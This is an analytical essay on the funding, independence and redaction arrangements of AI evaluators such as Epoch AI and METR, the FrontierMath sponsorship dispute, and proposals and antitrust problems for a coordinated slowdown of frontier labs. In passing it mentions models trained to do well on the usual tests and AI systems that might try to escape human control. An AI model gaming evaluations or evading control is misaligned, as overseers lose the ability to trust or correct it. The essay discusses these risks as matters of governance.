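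Early in 2025, Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many groups got about 80% of their budget from it. Todd also said the foundation had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might be sentient. Each decision may have been sensible, but a group in one of those areas could lose most of its income through no fault of its own.

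Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, depends on one donor more than most groups do. The donations with published amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $50 million, excluding small gifts and contract work, and Coefficient Giving gave roughly 96% of that. Its main grants came in June 2022, every April from 2023 to 2025, and October 2026, when it gave $22.7 million. For most of its history, Epoch has therefore needed Coefficient Giving to approve a grant about once a year.

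Very few people make these decisions. Late in 2025, Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators for technical safety, and they evaluated over $140 million of grants that year. Busy investigators can judge a clear, striking result more easily than a slow project that might prevent an accident, so grantees have a milder version of frontier companies' incentive to focus on capabilities. The first achievement METR lists in *Why donate?* is its finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months for six years. This research is important, but it measures what AI can do. A donor can understand it in one sentence, unlike most work on whether a safeguard will hold.

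METR has avoided relying on a single donor, but the cost of staff is a difficulty. It lists The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and many others among its supporters. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and that rising pay at AI companies makes this harder. As investors put more money into the labs, METR has to raise more to keep its own researchers.

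### FrontierMath and its unnamed sponsor

Epoch wanted to build a mathematics benchmark hard enough to challenge the best models, and it approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which became the core of FrontierMath. One forum user estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out what OpenAI got:

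- OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions, except for those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test.
- Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention that OpenAI had most of the answers.

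That came out in January 2025, after a post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and the post's author believed most of them expected the problems to stay with Epoch. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and advised readers to look closely at OpenAI's next claims.

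Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work" and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch AI said in its later statement that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch was free to mention a sponsor but not to name it. In that case, the contract explains only why Epoch withheld the sponsor's name.

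Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring, because outsiders had no obvious way to check it and companies often train on data without noticing.

Other critics thought that OpenAI could use the problems to speed up its research without training on them. Suppose a lab wants to test forty changes to its training method. If it has the questions and answers, it can try each change on a small model, compare the scores and keep the changes that help. If Epoch keeps the questions and tests only finished models, the lab gets just one score for each finished model. Some contributors may have thought they were building a warning system, but they were also giving one lab a better way to choose between designs.

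Others on the forum were less worried. One pointed out that labs already had plenty of hard problems to train on, and another thought the value of informing the world probably outweighed any speeding up. These are reasons to build the benchmark, but they don't justify hiding the sponsor from the people who wrote it.

Epoch's lead mathematician believed that o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% on Epoch's test. That model was different from the one in the demonstration and used less computing power, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but it suggests the public could learn little from a score that the sponsor had measured itself.

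Epoch still accepts money from AI companies but has changed what it discloses. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and it now publishes a list of its larger clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In 2026 it did a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI. Epoch also says it seeks full editorial independence and charges at least what consultants would, so that donors don't subsidise AI companies.

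### Results that warn and advertise

The same result from a test for dangerous abilities can alarm the public and encourage investors. On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A fund manager had more reason to trust this figure than Anthropic's own warnings, because it came from a nonprofit with no shares to sell.

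Investors also pay for such measurements directly. Epoch AI lists Sequoia Capital's public stock fund and a laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater among its clients. It also invests part of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that gains would let it do more when its work matters most.

Epoch has an unusually frank policy on whether its work speeds up AI. It acknowledges that many of its projects may advance the technology, describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether that is good, and chooses projects whose main purpose is public understanding. Donors can at least see that their money may advance AI. But the policy gives Epoch no reason to turn down a project that helps a lab much more than it informs the public.

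METR controls who sees sensitive results. In February, METR (2026) described its policy of sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about the most secret models, which they refer to by codename. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR has also suggested that companies could disclose some risks only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This would keep useful details from rivals while letting someone outside the company respond to a warning.

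However, the details are often the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't inspect. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have just trained their models to do well on the usual tests. When methods are this uncertain, other researchers need to see the data to find the mistakes.

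An evaluator can warn about a model and give rivals less help by publishing how capable the model is but not how the developer achieved it. METR's November assessment did roughly this. Even so, if a rival reads that AI has doubled Anthropic's speed, it learns that automating research is worth the money. Investors and rivals can act on such news within days, while a government may need years to pass a law, so a published warning may speed up the race before it leads to any restraint.

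### Who can edit an evaluator's report

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models for testing and for its own research and engineering. It has become stricter about donations from individuals. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from lab employees, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, someone who works at a frontier AI company.

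METR still can't do its work unless AI companies give it access. For years it had only informal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had tried out some tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others before they released models, but had no formal agreements guaranteeing access. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies typically give academic partners tightly restricted access and require approval before publication.

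The agreements have become more favourable to evaluators, but companies keep some control over what appears.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's FrontierMath contract with OpenAI, 2024 | Questions, answers and, at first, OpenAI's name | Epoch could publish any model's score |
| METR's report on four companies, spring 2026 | Non-public evidence | Each company approved which of its evidence METR could use |
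| METR's staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Non-public information | No veto |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors, from November 2026 | Confidential information | No veto, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team equipment, workspace and internal tools but kept the right to require some redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. OpenAI's terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), apply to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope.

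Redactions increased as METR gained deeper access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. That was no longer true of the assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November. Redactions meant to avoid speeding up rivals also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

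Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, mainly because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab employees. He argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

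METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, followed by an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about its threshold for automated AI research. METR has shown that it will embarrass a company that gives it access, although none of these agreements lets an evaluator delay a release.

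Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR meets both conditions. It would be even more independent if a law guaranteed its access, because Anthropic then couldn't shut out an evaluator it disliked.

### Money from Anthropic's shares

Evaluators and research groups that refuse the labs' money will give up more as more of it turns into donations. The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth was worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation and nearly three times as much at the price of its share sale in November, although the founders had not promised any more shares. Every $10 change in the share price now changes the pledge's value by about $13 billion, more than ninety times the total technical safety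 grants that Coefficient Giving's three investigators handled in 2025.

Staff have also pledged shares that could be worth billions, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or other causes. But even a few per cent would be a huge amount for such a small field.

Safety groups have lost a major funder before. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began giving large grants for work on AI risk, and some people left their jobs to start new projects. The fund collapsed with the FTX exchange that November, leaving many more people competing for the older donors' money. The comparison with Anthropic is limited, because Anthropic is a real business with revenue, but a field that expands on money tied to Anthropic's share price would suffer if the price fell.

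Critics worry more about what the new donors will want. Someone who made a fortune by building frontier models will probably believe that technical research can make these models safe, and may prefer to fund that research over a campaign to stop the companies. Even if no donor threatens it, a group that hopes for a grant next year may choose a different project or leave a sentence out of a report.

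There is also a case for the new money. Hundreds of donors would have a wider range of views than one foundation does, and would make groups less dependent on Coefficient Giving. Individuals can also pay for lobbying and controversial campaigns that a private foundation can't easily support. Some Anthropic employees have criticised the company in public and may be willing to fund others who do.

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement, has said that some groups supported it privately but didn't sign because they feared losing funding. He named no groups, so outsiders can't ask them, and he had a reason to suggest that his coalition was larger than its list of signatories. His claim is still believable, because a nonprofit that gets most of its income from one source would take a serious risk by signing, whether or not the donor would have minded.

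METR's rule keeps out gifts from Anthropic's staff, but not all money with ties to the company. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Refusing money from Anthropic's investors as well would exclude some of the people who have supported AI safety longest. METR must also compete for researchers with nonprofits that can accept Anthropic money, and with Anthropic itself, which can pay them in shares.

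## Agreements and laws that would slow every lab at once

Outside evaluators can warn about a dangerous model, but they can't delay it, and a lab that delays one may lose business to rivals that don't. Suppose three labs each earn $10 billion a quarter and each has a new model that would add $1 billion. A lab that spends three more months on safety tests while the others release their models misses the extra $1 billion and might lose another $3 billion as customers leave. If a shared rule makes all three wait, each misses only the $1 billion. Managers can also tell impatient investors that they won't get faster growth by moving their money to a rival under the same rule. In Gan's race model, too, labs accept delay for a much smaller gain in safety when one rule binds them all.

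A joint slowdown could save the labs money. If every frontier company cut its spending on research compute by a third, Anthropic would save over $3 billion in six months at its early 2026 spending rate without falling behind its competitors, unless its contracts obliged it to pay for the chips anyway. The savings would make a slowdown easier to defend to shareholders, but they would also give competition lawyers a reason to distrust it.

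A rule that slowed every lab would protect each one from its rivals, but investors who bought shares at prices based on rapid progress would still lose money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

### From a pause to a slower pace

Anthropic made the year's first proposal on 4 June. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic committed to researching these questions and holding discussions about them, but said only that it "expected" to slow down or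 pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Next Web objected in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* that Anthropic would keep building until the others agreed.

Later that month, Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the government block the release of a frontier model, much as a regulator can ground an aircraft. Under the proposal, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, outside testers would first examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic promised substantial money to support its legislative proposals, but Amodei did not offer to hold back the company's models until a law passed.

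The next call came on 28 July, when staff at several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

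The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and several of his co-founders among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and none of their companies promised to. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He also said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, so at least one lab had recently paused without waiting for the others.

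On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They called on the labs to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* nine days later. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models could teach them a great deal, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

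1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to its employees'.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a protection that a lab can't get by slowing down alone. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and also sells it compute, agreed in principle. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within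 nine hours.

The firm commitments that day were much smaller than the headlines suggested, because admitting evaluators doesn't slow a lab down. Anthropic had asked for a way to pause at the start of the summer, but Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and in his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it created no legally binding rules. The accord did not limit the rate of progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,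 summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company won't slow down alone. His reading fits the filing's business plan, which depends on having the best frontier models. A fund manager who bought shares on that basis would not expect Anthropic to let a rival overtake it.

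It also fits Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good. In November he acknowledged that a race to the top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's influence depends on its lead, slowing down while other labs don't reduces its influence as well as its revenue. After the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". The safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the remark in a list of complaints against the company, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better.

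Anthropic can slow down alone for a few weeks, as its November delay showed. It stopped promising an open-ended pause in February, and it wants any such pause to bind other labs too.

### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

Under a joint slowdown, each lab would gain most by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Anthropic points out that whoever carries on in secret could take the lead, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The chips and electricity used for training also have ordinary uses, so an inspector who finds a busy data centre still has to work out whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

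Stopping large training runs might not be enough either. A lab could spend six months on small experiments that make training more efficient, then start a much stronger model the day the pause ends. Inspectors would therefore need to see research as well as chips, and research is the kind of information companies most want to keep from rivals. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming, without revealing a lab's methods, that it had kept to a limit. But METR's assessment of Anthropic in November shows how much a company may still redact, and rivals in an agreement would each have to trust what evaluators said about the others.

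The problem is harder across borders. Anthropic cites the treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build. American labs and officials also fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Chinese developers have been closing the gap with models that anyone can download.

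Amodei wants democracies to deny China advanced chips while seeking an agreement with it. Chinese leaders may see little reason to agree to slow down when the countries asking are trying to keep them behind, although a chip shortage could also make them more willing to bargain. By November, Washington had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but would not show whether either side had slowed down.

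### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Under competition law, agreements between rivals are suspect because they usually harm customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the agreement's benefits.

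On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public remarks. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a law, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

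The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They have no internal documents, so they will have to persuade the court that several chief executives who endorsed a slower pace on the same day had made an agreement. Endorsing a rival's essay is not obviously a contract to delay a product. Lehane's remark is more useful to them, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to move.

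An agreement between AI labs to slow down may violate antitrust law even if the labs sincerely want to make AI safer. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a group of competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Labs would be making a very similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that racing makes AI less safe.

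Labs can already do several things with less legal risk. Each can slow down on its own, and they can lobby together for a law that would bind them all. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961. Felstead examines joint safety tests, shared information about dangers and pooled resources, all of which are easier to defend than an agreed date for the next model. In March, Lawfare published proposals for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A later Lawfare article treats a coordinated pause as the most serious form of the problem, because a leading company would be offering to stop work on its most profitable products if its competitors did too.

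The design of a pause could also affect the legal risk. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer and the others would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. The pause could be voluntary or required by an agreement among the developers, by contracts with one shared auditor, or by law. With a shared auditor, rivals wouldn't have to negotiate with each other, but a court might still infer an agreement between them from the contracts. A law would carry the least legal risk because the companies would be obeying the government.

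In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. A broad exemption could hide an ordinary cartel, in which labs agreed to spend less on research and keep their prices high. A narrower one could cover only agreements that a public agency had approved and could end, but it would still apply only in the United States. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) points out that the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

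### Laws that investors have to price in

A law changes a lab's funding incentives if breaking it costs enough for investors to notice. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and limits fines to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Investors would find it harder to ignore a regulator with the power to block releases. If there were a 20% chance that the regulator would delay a model by three months, and the model would earn $5 billion in that time, the expected loss would be $1 billion. Managers could then justify to shareholders who cared only about profit spending hundreds of millions of dollars on safety work.

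Anthropic's June framework includes some of the necessary provisions. According to The Decoder, it would require large developers to report on risks at least every six months and to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would help match developers with evaluators, to keep developers from choosing the most lenient one. That would weaken the commercial pressure on evaluators as well as on labs.

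A rule relieves the pressure to race only if it applies to every competitor. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Each company had reason to worry about what the other would sell in the meantime. Restricting one lab at a time may slow that lab, but it also gives an advantage to competitors that aren't yet restricted.

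Testing before release also doesn't stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei addressed this on 30 November by adding speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a general pacing requirement to his outline for a law. Investors would find these harder to accept than tests, since AI that builds AI is central to the growth Anthropic has offered them.

### Rules that might suit the leaders

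Critics suspect that large labs want rules that only large labs can afford to follow. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, likewise argued that acting on Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competition.

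They have a point. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, while a start-up earning $100 million would spend 20%. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). He also said, in remarks Fortune (2026) covered two days earlier, that the right rules could limit those companies' power and leave room for models that anyone can download. Anthropic's framework partly supports him, because its compute thresholds exempt small developers. But Anthropic expects to revise those thresholds as dangerous models become cheaper to train, and a newcomer challenging the leaders would eventually have to cross them.

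Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Whether a speed limit would favour Anthropic depends on its form. Suppose the leader trains its models with 100 units of compute and its closest rival uses 70. If a law lets each company increase its compute by 20% a year, the leader stays ahead. If the law instead caps every company at 120 units until they can show that larger models are safe, the rival can catch up. The second rule would reduce the leader's advantage, giving its investors more reason to oppose it.
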